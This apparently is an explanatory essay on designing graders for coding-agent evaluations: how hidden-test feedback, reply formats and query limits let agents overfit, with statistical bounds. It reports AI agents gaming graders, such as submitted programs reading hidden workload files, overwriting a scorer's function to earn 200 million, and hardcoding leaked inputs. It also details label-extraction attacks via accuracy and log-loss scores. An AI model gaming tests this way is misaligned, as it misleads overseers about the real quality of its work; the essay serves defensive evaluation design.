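# How much grading feedback a coding agent receives and how often it may ask for it

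## The grader, the hidden tests and the reply between them

A coding agent is a program that gives a large language model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can work on a programming task over many steps. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the language model alone and "agent" for the model plus its front-end, its tools and the policies that govern them. Researchers mostly judge such agents by running the code they produce. They write unit tests and count how many pass. Each test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with an expected output.

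An agent that can read every test can write code that satisfies the tests and little else, so evaluators usually split them. The agent may read the public tests and run them as often as it likes. The hidden tests decide the grade, and the agent does not get their code, inputs or expected outputs. In SWE-AGI, a benchmark of 22 tasks that ask for whole parsers, decoders and similar systems, the public tests make up 10% of the total. *SpecBench* (2026) compares pass rates on visible and held-out tests to measure what can go wrong when an agent works towards tests it can see. The difference between the two rates grows with task complexity. In one of the database tasks, the visible tests cover three kinds of SQL clause one at a time, while the held-out tests can combine all three in a single query.

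The grader is the program that runs the hidden tests on the agent's work. It may send back a reply, which can be one word, a score, a list of results or an error message. A query is a submission that gets a reply, and the transcript is all the replies an agent has received so far. When the agent cannot see the tests, it can learn about them only from the transcript and from what the task description implies.

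### A grader outside the agent's reach

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) uses the strict kind of grader. The agent starts with a description of the required behaviour, a list of the interfaces the software must offer, and an empty folder inside a container (a sealed-off software environment with its own files). When the agent finishes, it writes a marker file. A separate program then copies the folder into a fresh container without network access, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The test output goes into a log for the researchers and is never shown to the agent. For example, the agent has read the requirement behind one test for a configuration-file parser, but it hasn't seen the test itself, which passes in a special number type and checks that 0.1 survives without rounding error.

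Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent evaluations, added a similar arrangement in May 2026. The grader's sandbox receives only the files that task authors choose to copy from the agent's sandbox. This adds a security boundary but is less convenient, because the grader can inspect only copied files, not a running process. Some benchmarks, including *sudo L7* (2026), still grade in the agent's own container. To compensate, *sudo L7* adds its grading criteria to the container only after the agent's turn has ended, and its grader records signs of tampering for every attempt.

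The submitted program has to be isolated as well as the agent, because it may have access to files that the agent can't open. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent searches for better programs by sending candidates to a scoring server. On one load-balancing task, the agent could not open the file of hidden workloads, but the programs it submitted could, and those that read it raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. On a signal-processing task, a candidate ran in the same process as the scorer, replaced the scorer's correlation function with one that returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Running candidates in a separate process with access only to public files prevents both exploits.

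If these protections work, the agent can neither read nor edit the tests, and its program can access only the inputs the grader feeds it. The agent can then learn about the tests only through the grader's reply, and the designer chooses how much the reply reveals and how often the agent may ask for it. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) formalizes both choices for a course in which students may use AI freely. A server computes the full score *E*(*π*) of a submitted program *π* on hidden data but releases only a coarsened version, *ψ*(*E*(*π*)), at most *q* times. The function *ψ* may return a pass or fail, a rough score band or a leaderboard position. The server may not release hidden inputs, hidden outputs or errors on single instances.

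Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a separate option for each of these two settings. According to its documentation page *ReAct Agent*, an evaluator can set the number of attempts, which is one by default, and the message that follows a wrong answer. Benchmarks use very different settings. Zero2Repo returns no feedback. SWE-AGI returns pass or fail and lets the agent resubmit until it passes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues return a numerical score for every candidate, with up to 100 candidates per run in part of their experiments.

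A detailed reply can come from tests other than the ones that decide the grade. In the coding experiments of *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), the model can see a failing test's input, the model's output and the expected output, but only for public tests. On one of the two coding benchmarks, a random half of each problem's tests stays private. Tests or data that developers withhold from the work like this and use only to measure the result are called a holdout.

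### A date parser with 200 hidden inputs

The running example is an invented task. An agent has to write a function that takes a date as somebody typed it, such as "3 March 2024", "2024-03-03" or "03/04/24", and returns it in a standard form. The agent has a written description and a few public tests, and it may submit up to 20 times. The grader holds 200 hidden inputs, each paired with the date its writer meant. The measured score is the percentage of these inputs that the function gets right, so each input is worth half a percentage point. The example doesn't specify what the grader's reply contains, because that is what will vary. The next section covers how many bits of information each kind of reply carries.

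The measured score is a stand-in for the population score, which is the share the function would get right on unlimited new dates typed by the same kind of people. Anyone who wants to use the function cares about the population score. Overfitting is a rise in the measured score without a matching rise in the population score.

### Disclosure and selection

A reply can damage the measurement in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

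Disclosure occurs when the reply reveals the content of a test. Suppose the date parser crashes on a hidden input and the grader forwards the traceback, the error report that a failing program prints. The traceback may include the string "03/04/24" and the expected answer, 3 April 2024. The agent can then add a line that returns 3 April 2024 for that exact string, which raises the measured score by half a point but barely improves how the parser handles other dates.

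Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that their own system leaked test inputs to the agent through its feedback. On the load-balancing task, the server sent the agent whatever a candidate program printed, presumably to help with debugging, and it replayed the same workloads in the same order on every evaluation. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained hardcoded answers for them. In the strongest run, the score rose to 0.201, against 0.153 for the best program that did not exploit the leak. Hiding the workload file from the agent would not have prevented this, because the grader had to give each program its inputs and then returned what the program printed. The researchers now withhold printed output and error messages from the feedback.

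An agent can also overfit by selection without such a leak. Suppose 12 of the 200 hidden inputs are dates like "03/04/24", and that in the population half the writers put the day first and half put the month first. No parser can get more than half of these dates right in the long run. But in the grader's set, seven of the 12 happen to have the month first and five have the day first. If an agent submits a version for each order and keeps the one that scores better, it gets two more inputs right than it would with the other version, which raises its score by one percentage point. On new dates, the version it kept does no better on average. The agent makes this choice without seeing any hidden input or learning which ones changed its score.

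The more versions an agent submits, the more luck can raise its best score. If 20 parsers would each get 90% of all dates right, and their failures on the hidden inputs are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score close to 94% on average. Real versions written by one agent tend to fail on the same strings, which narrows the gap between the best score and the true 90%. The 94% is therefore a rough ceiling for simply picking the highest-scoring version, rather than a forecast.

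The top entry in a noisy ranking has probably benefited from luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this effect inflates top scores on public leaderboards for language models. Among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, two tied for first at 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 percentage points. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation.

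Their correction assumes a fixed pool of entries and covers only the effect of sorting them. An agent with 20 submissions can do more than sort, because its submissions are adaptive, meaning that it chooses each one based on earlier replies. If it finds that month-first scores better, it can keep that choice and try two ways of reading two-digit years, then two ways of handling misspelt months, and luck can raise its score a little at every step. A later section gives bounds on how large this effect can get.

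Returning only a score instead of error messages stops the grader from revealing test content directly, but it doesn't prevent selection, which needs only the score. Limiting the number of queries reduces selection, but a single detailed traceback can still disclose a test on the first query. The two problems overlap slightly, since an agent that changes its answer to one input at a time could work out individual expected outputs from scores alone.

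### Which tests or tasks form the sample

Both kinds of overfitting depend on the difference between a sample and the population it comes from, and the literature on coding agents uses "sample" at two scales. For the date parser, the sample is the 200 hidden inputs and the population is all the date strings the function might receive. For a benchmark, the sample is its set of tasks, so SWE-bench Verified has a sample size of 500, however many unit tests each task has.

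Zero2Repo has 17 tasks, with 144 groups of tests between them. When estimating how well an agent builds repositories in general, the sample size is 17, not 144. Adding tests to each task would check each repository more closely but wouldn't increase the sample size. A task's score can also differ greatly from the share of tests passed, because scoring is all-or-nothing. Of the 121 failed submissions that the grader ran to completion, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and all of them scored zero.

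Who does the selecting often changes too. Within a task, the agent picks among its own submissions, while across a benchmark the selector is more often a developer choosing among versions of an agent or a reader choosing the top of a leaderboard.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the benchmark scale. An agent has some probability *ρ* of solving each task, and the quantity of interest is the average of *ρ* over the whole population of tasks. With *M* tasks and *N* independent runs on each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

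(*τ*² + *s*²/*N*) / *M*,

where *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* between tasks and *s*² is the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), the run-to-run noise on a single task. Repeating the runs shrinks the second term only. The first falls only as the number of tasks grows, so an evaluator who runs the same 17 tasks a thousand times will know the agent's score on those 17 very precisely and still be unsure about the eighteenth. A deterministic date parser has no run-to-run noise, and the uncertainty about its population score comes entirely from which 200 strings the grader happens to hold.

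All this assumes that the sample was drawn at random. Milletarì and Kundu call independent draws a modelling assumption that the construction of a benchmark does not guarantee. The same caution applies to the tests within a task. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) ties conclusions about a program's reliability to tests drawn from its "operational profile", the distribution of inputs it will meet in use. Programmers often pick awkward cases on purpose instead. Software engineers call this directed testing, and they call it operational testing when the inputs come from the profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) applies the same distinction to autonomous vehicles. On a suite full of awkward cases, a program can score well below its population score without any overfitting. The 200 inputs in the running example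 are stipulated to be random draws, and a reader who applies the later formulas to a real test suite should check how far that holds.

### Why designers give feedback at all

A grader that never replies avoids both problems while the agent works. Many designers still let it reply, mainly because agents are poor judges of their own code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When asked to review a finished implementation, they judged it correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A single "verification failed" message after each failed request, with one chance to repair the code, raised completion to 59%. Naming the failing test helped more.

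Probably little of that gain is overfitting. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the information mattered, not just the extra attempt. Requests that built on repaired code also failed no more often than requests that built on code that was right from the start, which would be hard to explain if the repairs had merely satisfied the tests. However, the repairs increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points.

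*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports a result in the same direction for professional tasks, most of them outside programming. Across 17 configurations of models and tools, giving diagnostic feedback after a failure and allowing one resubmission raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 points over a single submission without feedback. The comparison changes both the information and the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

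Another argument for feedback is realism. UK AISI's documentation notes that an engineer may try several times to fix a bug, with tests reporting success or failure after each attempt, and an evaluation that allows one blind submission measures a different skill. Systems like AgentDiscover rely entirely on feedback, since the agent improves its programs by reading the score of the last one. Shrivastava's course design tries to keep the benefit of feedback and protect the grade by using two hidden test sets. Students can query one during development, up to a fixed limit, and the final grade comes from the other, which has never returned any feedback.

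## What a grader's reply reveals about the hidden tests

The number of different replies a grader can send limits how much an agent can learn from one of them. With *R* possible replies, one reply carries at most log₂ *R* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A grader that returns "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per query. A grader that returns how many of the 200 hidden inputs the date parser handled correctly has 201 possible replies, from 0 to 200, so it reveals at most log₂ 201, or about 7.65, bits per query. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of reply.

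| Reply about the 200 hidden inputs | Possible replies | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| "Valid format" or "invalid format" | 2 | 1, but not about the tests |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict type: accepted, wrong answer, time limit, crash | 4 | 2 |
| Number of inputs passed | 201 | 7.65 |
| Index of the first failure, or none | 201 | 7.65 |
| Pass or fail for each input | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 |
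| One assertion message of 83 characters | 95⁸³ | about 545 |
| Traceback with printed output, cut at 2,000 characters | 95²⁰⁰⁰ | about 13,100 |

In the last two rows, each position can hold any of 95 printable characters. These rows give very loose upper bounds, because most of an error message is predictable. The 2,000-character limit comes from *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, which applies it to feedback on public tests.

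Shorter replies also tend to carry less information than their maximum. Suppose the parser gets 90% of dates right and its failures are unrelated. The chance that it passes all 200 inputs is below one in a billion, so the agent can predict the reply "fail" and learns almost nothing from it. A count of passed inputs would carry roughly 4 bits even if the agent already knew the 90% rate, since the count could fall almost anywhere between 170 and 190.

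### Silence, verdicts and counts

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a grading framework that sends the agent no feedback. Only the person running the evaluation sees the results.

A format check can be nearly as safe. If the rules for a valid submission are public, the agent could run the check itself, so the reply only saves it from wasting a submission on a missing file. The *Grading Environment* page for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, lists a verdict of this sort, "Protocol Violation", for programs that do not follow the required protocol. However, if the grader checks the format of what the program *outputs* on hidden inputs, the result depends on those inputs and reveals something about them.

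A pass/fail reply gives one result for all the hidden tests together. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports that the verifier in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, returns a binary reward, although the paper used hidden tests only for offline grading. An agent that gets a pass/fail reply while working can use it to decide whether to stop, but can learn about a single test only when its code already passes all the others. For example, if the date parser fails only on one date written with slashes, an agent that tries the other day-month order and gets a pass learns which order the test requires.

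Online judges, the servers that grade programming-contest entries, usually report the type of failure. *Grading Systems for Algorithmic Contests* (Erdősné Németh and Zsakó, 2018) lists the common codes: accepted, wrong answer, compile error, runtime error, time limit exceeded and memory limit exceeded. Some judges also give the cause of a runtime error, such as a segmentation fault (an illegal memory access). Under International Collegiate Programming Contest rules, the judge returns either "accepted" or the first error.

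These codes help more than their two or three bits suggest, because they indicate what kind of repair to try. A time-limit verdict calls for a faster algorithm, and a crash often means an unusual input. But the codes can also mislead. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the failure type depends on the first failed test and need not describe every fault in the program. For example, a program that an agent speeds up after a time-limit verdict may also give wrong answers.

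Even a short reply can let the agent check for a feature of its choosing in the hidden tests, because the agent has some control over how its own program fails. For example, it can write a date parser that crashes on purpose whenever the input contains a slash. The verdict "crash" then confirms that the hidden tests include a date with a slash.

With a count, the agent can measure how the hidden set is made up. The running example has 12 ambiguous slash dates, seven with the month first and five with the day first. If the parser gets 170 of the other 188 inputs right, a month-first version scores 177, a day-first version scores 175, and a version that refuses ambiguous dates scores 170. From these three scores the agent can work out how many ambiguous dates there are and how they split, but not what any of the 12 strings are.

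The IOI's reply is coarser than a count of individual tests passed, because it groups the tests and awards a group's points only if every test in the group passes. If the date parser's inputs formed five groups, there would be 32 possible patterns of passed and failed groups, or 5 bits of information.

The index of the first failure has the same ceiling as the count, but an agent can use it to learn about specific tests. If the grader always runs the tests in the same order and the index moves from 37 to 52 after a change, the agent knows that the change fixed test 37 and that the next 14 tests pass. The count can't show this, because one repair and one new failure leave it unchanged. But the index contains no information about tests after the first failure. Shuffling the order for every submission would remove most of the index's value, leaving only a noisy sign of how often the program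 fails.

A list of results for each test contains both the count and the index. By comparing the lists for the month-first and day-first parsers, the agent can find the 12 tests that changed and see which date order each one requires. But it can't write a special case for a string it hasn't seen. By contrast, in a yes-or-no prediction contest where participants have the test inputs, the same list would reveal every answer.

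### Messages that contain a test

An assertion is a line in a test that states what must be true, and when it fails, the test runner prints a message. Here is an invented one for the date parser:

```
AssertionError: parse_date("1 May 68") returned "2068-05-01", expected "1968-05-01"
```

The agent could have computed the returned value itself. What it gains is the input and the expected output, which is everything it needs for a special case:

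```
if text == "1 May 68":
    return "1968-05-01"
```

Like the special case for "03/04/24" in the previous section, this one raises the measured score but does little for new dates. A rule for choosing the century of a two-digit year would be a better repair. But a single example doesn't show where the rule should switch centuries, so the agent would have to guess. A wrong guess could break other tests, a risk the special case avoids. If the rule would fix only this hidden input, even a correct rule would score no higher than the special case.

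The effect is larger where no general rule could get every case right. A day-first parser fails on the seven month-first slash dates. If the grader sends the message for every failure, the agent can add seven special cases and get all 12 ambiguous dates right. This gains 3.5 percentage points but doesn't improve the parser on new dates.

Houlamy and colleagues give an example of an expected value worth hiding. One task in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". An agent that sees the hidden value "ace" can hard-code it without implementing the feature.

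A traceback usually includes more than the failed assertion. pytest, a widely used Python test runner, normally prints the failing test function's source code up to the line that failed. If the function contains several assertions, the agent also sees the inputs and expected outputs of the earlier ones, which its program passed. Captured output, the text that the program printed during the test, often follows.

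*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* shows how a designer can limit such a reply. On one of its two coding benchmarks, if any test crashes, the feedback gives the error message and input of the first one that did. If none crashes, it reports the first timeout, then a format problem if there was no timeout, and otherwise at most two wrong answers, chosen for their short inputs and outputs. The feedback also shortens tracebacks to three steps inside the submitted solution, which removes the test's own code. These limits keep the text readable for a model, but they would not protect hidden tests. At two wrong answers per reply, 20 submissions could reveal 40 of the date parser's 200 inputs, along with their answers.

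### Test names, exceptions, printed output and run time

Test names can reveal what the hidden tests check even if the grader deletes the assertion message, and they are easy to overlook because they look like labels. A name such as `test_two_digit_year_after_current_year_means_1900s` gives away a rule. When a test runs once for each entry in a list of values, pytest by default builds the names from those values. A grader that returns only the names of failed tests could then reveal both an input and its expected output, as in `test_parse[1 May 68-1968-05-01]`.

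Exception text can contain the test input even if the grader removes all test code, because the error arises inside the agent's program. If the parser uses Python's standard date function with the wrong format, the message reads `time data '03/04/24' does not match format '%Y-%m-%d'`. A failed lookup in a table of month names prints the misspelt month. An agent can also raise its own exceptions with the whole input in the message, perhaps just as ordinary debugging practice.

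Printed output can leak the hidden tests in the same way, and it leaked the workloads from Farahbakhsh and colleagues' server, as the previous section described. A designer who blocks printing may still report run time. Suppose the grader allows two seconds per input and reports each time to a tenth of a second. A parser can then choose among 20 possible delays before it answers, which conveys about 4.3 bits per input, or about 860 bits over the 200 tests. That is more than four times as much as the pass/fail list conveys. Reported memory use can leak information in a similar way. The grader reveals far less if it reports only the longest time over all tests, or only whether the program kept within the limit.

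Contest organizers have faced this problem with human contestants. IOI's *ISC procedures and policies*, a document from the olympiad's scientific committee, refers to a 2021 rule against extracting test data through the feedback system and tailoring solutions to it. Someone still has to enforce such a rule, and a special case written for a particular test may be hard to distinguish from a clumsy but honest fix.

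### What a cleaned reply keeps

A grader can safely return anything the agent could have found out without the hidden tests. Compile errors are the clearest case, because compilation happens before any test runs. Most online judges show the compiler's output, according to Erdősné Németh and Zsakó, and the IOI 2025 system also shows contestants the exact compile command. It is also safe to report a missing function or a failure on a public test. However, the compiler must not have access to the test files, because source code can include other files and the compiler may quote them in its errors.

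Some evidence suggests that agents make good use of this part of the reply. In *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent could revise its solutions to 100 problems on the practice site LeetCode up to twice, using only judge verdicts and execution data such as run time. Across five programming languages, compile errors fell from 21 to zero and wrong answers fell from 50 to 20. These totals don't trace individual repairs, but they are consistent with the idea that agents can fix compile errors without knowing anything about the tests.

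Runtime errors are harder to clean. A grader might report the exception type and the line of the agent's code that failed, but drop the message. The line number still shows which part of the program a hidden input reached, which is at most about 6 bits of information for a 60-line parser. It seems safer to build the reply from a short list of permitted fields than to delete suspicious parts from the raw text. The designer can count the possible values of each field, but to write a reliable filter they would have to anticipate every way an input could appear.

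SplitBench keeps the expected answers out of the environment that runs the agent's program. That environment receives the test inputs and returns the program's results, which a separate trusted component compares with the expected answers. The environment's full error output could therefore reveal the inputs, but it couldn't reveal an expected answer unless the program had computed that answer itself.

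A cleaned reply can also name the kind of mistake without showing the test. For a problem about finding the shortest path through a network, Erdősné Németh and Zsakó suggest messages such as "wrong path length" or a notice that a point occurs twice on the path. The date parser's grader could similarly return "wrong century" or "day and month swapped". Such a message points the agent towards a general fix, and without the test string, the agent can't write a special case for it. Erdősné Németh and Zsakó had students in mind and consider detailed feedback essential for practice.

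Some systems have a language model write the explanation. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested this with "teacher" models, some of which could see the correct answer or a full solution. Another model checked the teachers' responses and judged that at most 5% gave the solution away. The risk of a leak grows with the number of replies. If each of 20 replies had an independent 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

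A failing input can also come from outside the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter to examine a program using only the problem statement and a place to run code, and to write inputs that expose suspected faults. It succeeded on 63% of the incorrect programs in their benchmarks. An agent could receive such an input in full without learning anything about the grader's tests, as long as nobody used those tests to select what Arbiter reports.

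Cleaning the grader's reply also removes some information that would have helped an honest repair. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation. A later section compares how different replies affect both success and cheating.

### Recovering labels from exact accuracy

A grader that returns only a score can still reveal answers. Suppose an agent can see 1,000 pictures, each with a hidden yes-or-no label, and the grader returns the exact accuracy of the agent's guesses. If the first set of guesses scores 51.2%, changing one guess and resubmitting moves the score to 51.3% or 51.1%, and either result reveals that picture's label. Repeating this one picture at a time reveals every label in 1,000 queries, including the first, because the last label can be worked out from the first score and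 the other 999 labels.

The agent can use fewer queries by changing several guesses at once. Suppose it has guessed "no" for pictures A, B, C and D. If it switches a group of them to "yes", the change in accuracy shows how many in the group are "yes". It tries the groups ABD, ACD and BCD, and finds two, two and one "yes" labels. The first two groups differ only in having B or C, so B and C have the same label. The last two differ only in having A or B, so A is "yes" and B is "no". Then C is also "no", and D must be "yes". Each of the 16 possible labellings gives a different set of three counts, so three queries always settle four labels. For 1,000 labels, that means 750 queries after the first one.

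Counting bits gives a lower limit on the number of queries an agent needs. The answer key contains 1,000 bits, and a reply with 1,001 possible values carries at most 9.97, so no method can guarantee the full key in fewer than 101 queries. The true minimum is probably higher. If the labels are random, the first score will almost always fall between 45% and 55%, so it carries only about 6 bits. If later replies carried no more than that, the agent would need at least 166 queries.

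The same 1,000 labels show how much the form of the reply matters:

- With a per-item list of right and wrong guesses, one query is enough.
- With the index of the first wrong guess, the agent can correct that guess and resubmit, which takes about 500 queries if half of its guesses start out wrong.
- With pass/fail, it would have to guess the whole key at once, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

The index has the same maximum number of bits as the accuracy score, so the bit count sets a minimum number of queries but doesn't show how easily an agent can reach that minimum.

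A coding agent faces another obstacle because it usually doesn't have the hidden inputs. It has to guess a string such as "03/04/24", change the parser's answer for that string alone and see whether the count changes. This might work for short, common dates, but it won't work for a test that uses a long, unusual file. Exact scores are therefore most dangerous where the inputs are public or easy to guess. The section on submission limits describes a case where agents at Anthropic recovered hidden labels.

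### Log loss and rounding

Some scores reveal more about the hidden labels than accuracy does. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) examines log loss, which many prediction contests use. Contestants submit a probability for each possible class of each example. The grader takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct class and averages it over all examples. Contestants can choose probabilities so that each answer contributes a different, recognizable amount to the score, whereas every label changes accuracy by the same amount.

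Whitehill illustrates this with two examples and three classes. For the first example, the contestant submits probabilities whose contributions to the loss would be 2, 1 and about 0.70. For the second, they would be 8, 4 and about 0.02. These give nine possible average losses:

| | Second example is class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example is class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
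| Class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the grader reports 3, the first example must be class 1 and the second class 2, so one reply reveals both labels. Rounding to one decimal place wouldn't prevent this, because all nine values would still differ. Rounding to whole numbers would help a little, since 1.01 and 0.51 would both become 1.

Whitehill tried the method in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. The task was to classify cervical scans into three categories, and the first-stage grader returned the log loss on all 512 test images, up to five times a day. He used 98 queries to recover every label, mostly six at a time, without training a classifier. His loss of 0.00000 tied him for fourth place out of 848. The 512 images made up a quarter of the test set used for the final ranking. He had submitted equal probabilities for the rest, and fell to 225th.

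The 512 labels contain about 811 bits, so each reply supplied a little over 8. The spacing between possible scores limited him. Six labels have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and each combination must produce a different loss. If no probability may be smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, the loss can range over about 34.5, and the smallest gap between *m*-label combinations can be at most 34.5/(3^*m* − 1). That is 0.047 for six labels and 0.0006 for ten. His smallest gap for six labels was 0.0015, well below this bound, and he found no usable set of probabilities for seven.

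Rounding works by making the steps between reported scores wider than these gaps. The grader averages over all 512 images, so a gap of 0.0015 among six of them shrinks to about 0.000018 in the published score, which is visible with five decimals but not with four. Four decimals would still have been enough for Whitehill's four-label probabilities, which had wider gaps, so rounding away one more digit would have raised the number of queries from 98 to about 128, a modest gain for the organizers.

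He also simulated a harder version in which the grader scores an unknown quarter of 2,048 examples. Blind guessing would get 33.3% of the labels right. The attack got 93.6% right when the score had five decimals, 78.7% with four, 59.4% with three, 47.8% with two and 38.8% with one. The simulated contestant always tested four labels at a time, however coarse the score was. Testing fewer per query might recover more labels, so these percentages may understate how much a rounded score can leak.

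*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score, if it isn't rounded, can reveal every label in a yes-or-no test set of any size. The attacker assigns a different prime number to each example and chooses the predicted probabilities so that the score encodes the product of the primes for the "yes" examples. In the paper's five-label example, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The product recovered from the score is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are "yes". No other labelling fits, because every whole number has only one prime factorization.

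Recovering the labels from a single query requires arithmetic of unlimited precision. With *φ* bits of precision and *N* labels, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1 + *Nφ*2^(−*φ*/4), so an attacker with less precision needs more queries. Adding noise to the score is a less reliable defense than limiting precision. An attacker who knows the largest possible error and has unlimited precision can still, in theory, recover the labels with one query by submitting probabilities extreme enough to separate the possible losses by more than the noise. The computation takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large test sets.

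An attacker can't do this with an accuracy score or a count of passed tests, because each test can change the score by at most one step. Scores that average numerical error over hidden inputs, as some coding tasks use, are closer to log loss. If the error on each input is uncapped, a program can return answers of very different sizes to make particular inputs stand out in the average. Capping each input's contribution would limit this before any rounding.

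For the date parser, rounding the score to the nearest 5 percentage points leaves 21 possible replies, or 4.4 bits. Each input is worth half a point, so changing a single answer usually doesn't change the reply. An agent could get around this by deliberately breaking answers until the score is at the edge of a rounding step, where changing one more answer changes the reply. Finding the edge takes extra queries, so rounding protects the tests best when the grader also limits the number of queries.

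## How repeated queries fit a program to the hidden tests

Suppose the agent writes one date parser without any feedback, and the grader runs it on 200 inputs drawn independently from the population. The measured score will differ from the population score through luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the difference is large. For *n* independent tests, the chance that the two scores lie more than *ε* apart is at most

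2 exp(−2*nε*²).

With 200 tests, the measured score is within 9.6 percentage points of the population score with 95% confidence.

Suppose the agent writes 20 parsers before it submits any of them. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the 20 measured scores differs from its population score by more than *ε* is therefore at most 40 exp(−2*nε*²), which falls to 5% at *ε* = 0.129. With at least 95% probability, all 20 scores, including the highest, are within 12.9 points of their population scores. For a million parsers written in advance, the margin would be 20.9 points. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of programs only through its logarithm.

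### Why adaptive submissions need another argument

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a program that doesn't depend on the tests, but an adaptive agent's tenth parser does, because the agent wrote it after reading nine replies. If the grader had held 200 other strings, the replies would have differed and the agent might have written a different tenth parser. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives this dependence as the reason the classical error bounds fail on contest leaderboards.

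For any given program, most test sets are representative. But every test set is badly unrepresentative for some programs, and an agent that revises its program in response to the grader's replies may end up with one of those. In the extreme case, a parser stores the 200 hidden strings with their answers and returns an error for everything else. It scores 100%, but its population score is close to zero. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If somebody had written the parser before the draw, the grader would almost certainly have drawn other strings, but an agent can write it after the draw if the grader's replies include failing inputs.

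A useful union bound for this case has to count only the programs that the replies could have led the agent to write. A bound over every program the agent could write would also cover this case, but it would be too loose to be useful. There are 95²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 2,000 printable characters, and for that many programs the formula gives an error of 477 percentage points.

### Counting transcripts

A coding agent's language model picks its words partly at random, but suppose those random choices are settled before the hidden tests are drawn. The first submission is then a fixed program. If the grader replies to each submission with one bit, there are at most two possible second submissions, one for each reply, and at most four possible third submissions. These possibilities form a tree in which each path is one possible transcript. The tree doesn't depend on the hidden tests, which determine only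 which path the agent takes.

Every program in the tree is therefore a program fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. If the agent's final program depends on the tests only through the transcript, and *M* transcripts are possible, the final program is one of at most *M* programs. The union bound gives a failure chance of at most 2*M* exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* shows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured and population scores differ by at most

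√( ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (2*n*) ).

Blum and Hardt use such a tree in their proof about the Ladder, a scoring rule that a later section describes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version. If each fixed transcript leads to a bad outcome with probability at most *β*, then the agent's real run leads to one with probability at most *Mβ*. The bad outcome can be anything, including overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the bound in the square-root form above and applies it to AI agents that train machine-learning models.

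By this formula, a designer who wants to keep the error within 10 points at 95% confidence needs about 185 tests if the grader returns nothing, and about 35 more for each bit it returns. This holds however clever or dishonest the agent is, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its submissions.

The bound assumes that *M* counts all the feedback the agent could receive. The designer must fix the reply format and the maximum number of submissions before the run. Bertran and colleagues warn that choosing these limits after seeing the transcript invalidates the bound. The replies must also be the agent's only source of information about the tests. Any reported run times belong in the count. If a model saw the hidden tests during training, no count of replies includes what it learned from them.

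### The date parser with 20 submissions

For this calculation, suppose that the 200 inputs include no ambiguous dates, so a correct parser could pass them all. The grader replies "pass" only if the program passes on every input, and the agent stops at its first pass. The tree then has no branches, because the agent makes another submission only after a "fail". The agent can reach only 20 programs, just as if it had written them all in advance.

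Consider a reachable program that fails on a share *p* of new dates. It passes all 200 tests with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is at most e^(−200*p*). The chance that any of up to 20 such programs gets through is at most 20e^(−200*p*). This equals 5% when

*p* = (ln 20 + ln 20)/200 ≈ 0.03.

If an agent is allowed 20 attempts, a program that passes all 200 tests has a true failure rate below 3%, with 95% confidence. The limit would be 1.5% if the agent were allowed only one attempt, and it would rise to only 5% with 1,000 attempts.

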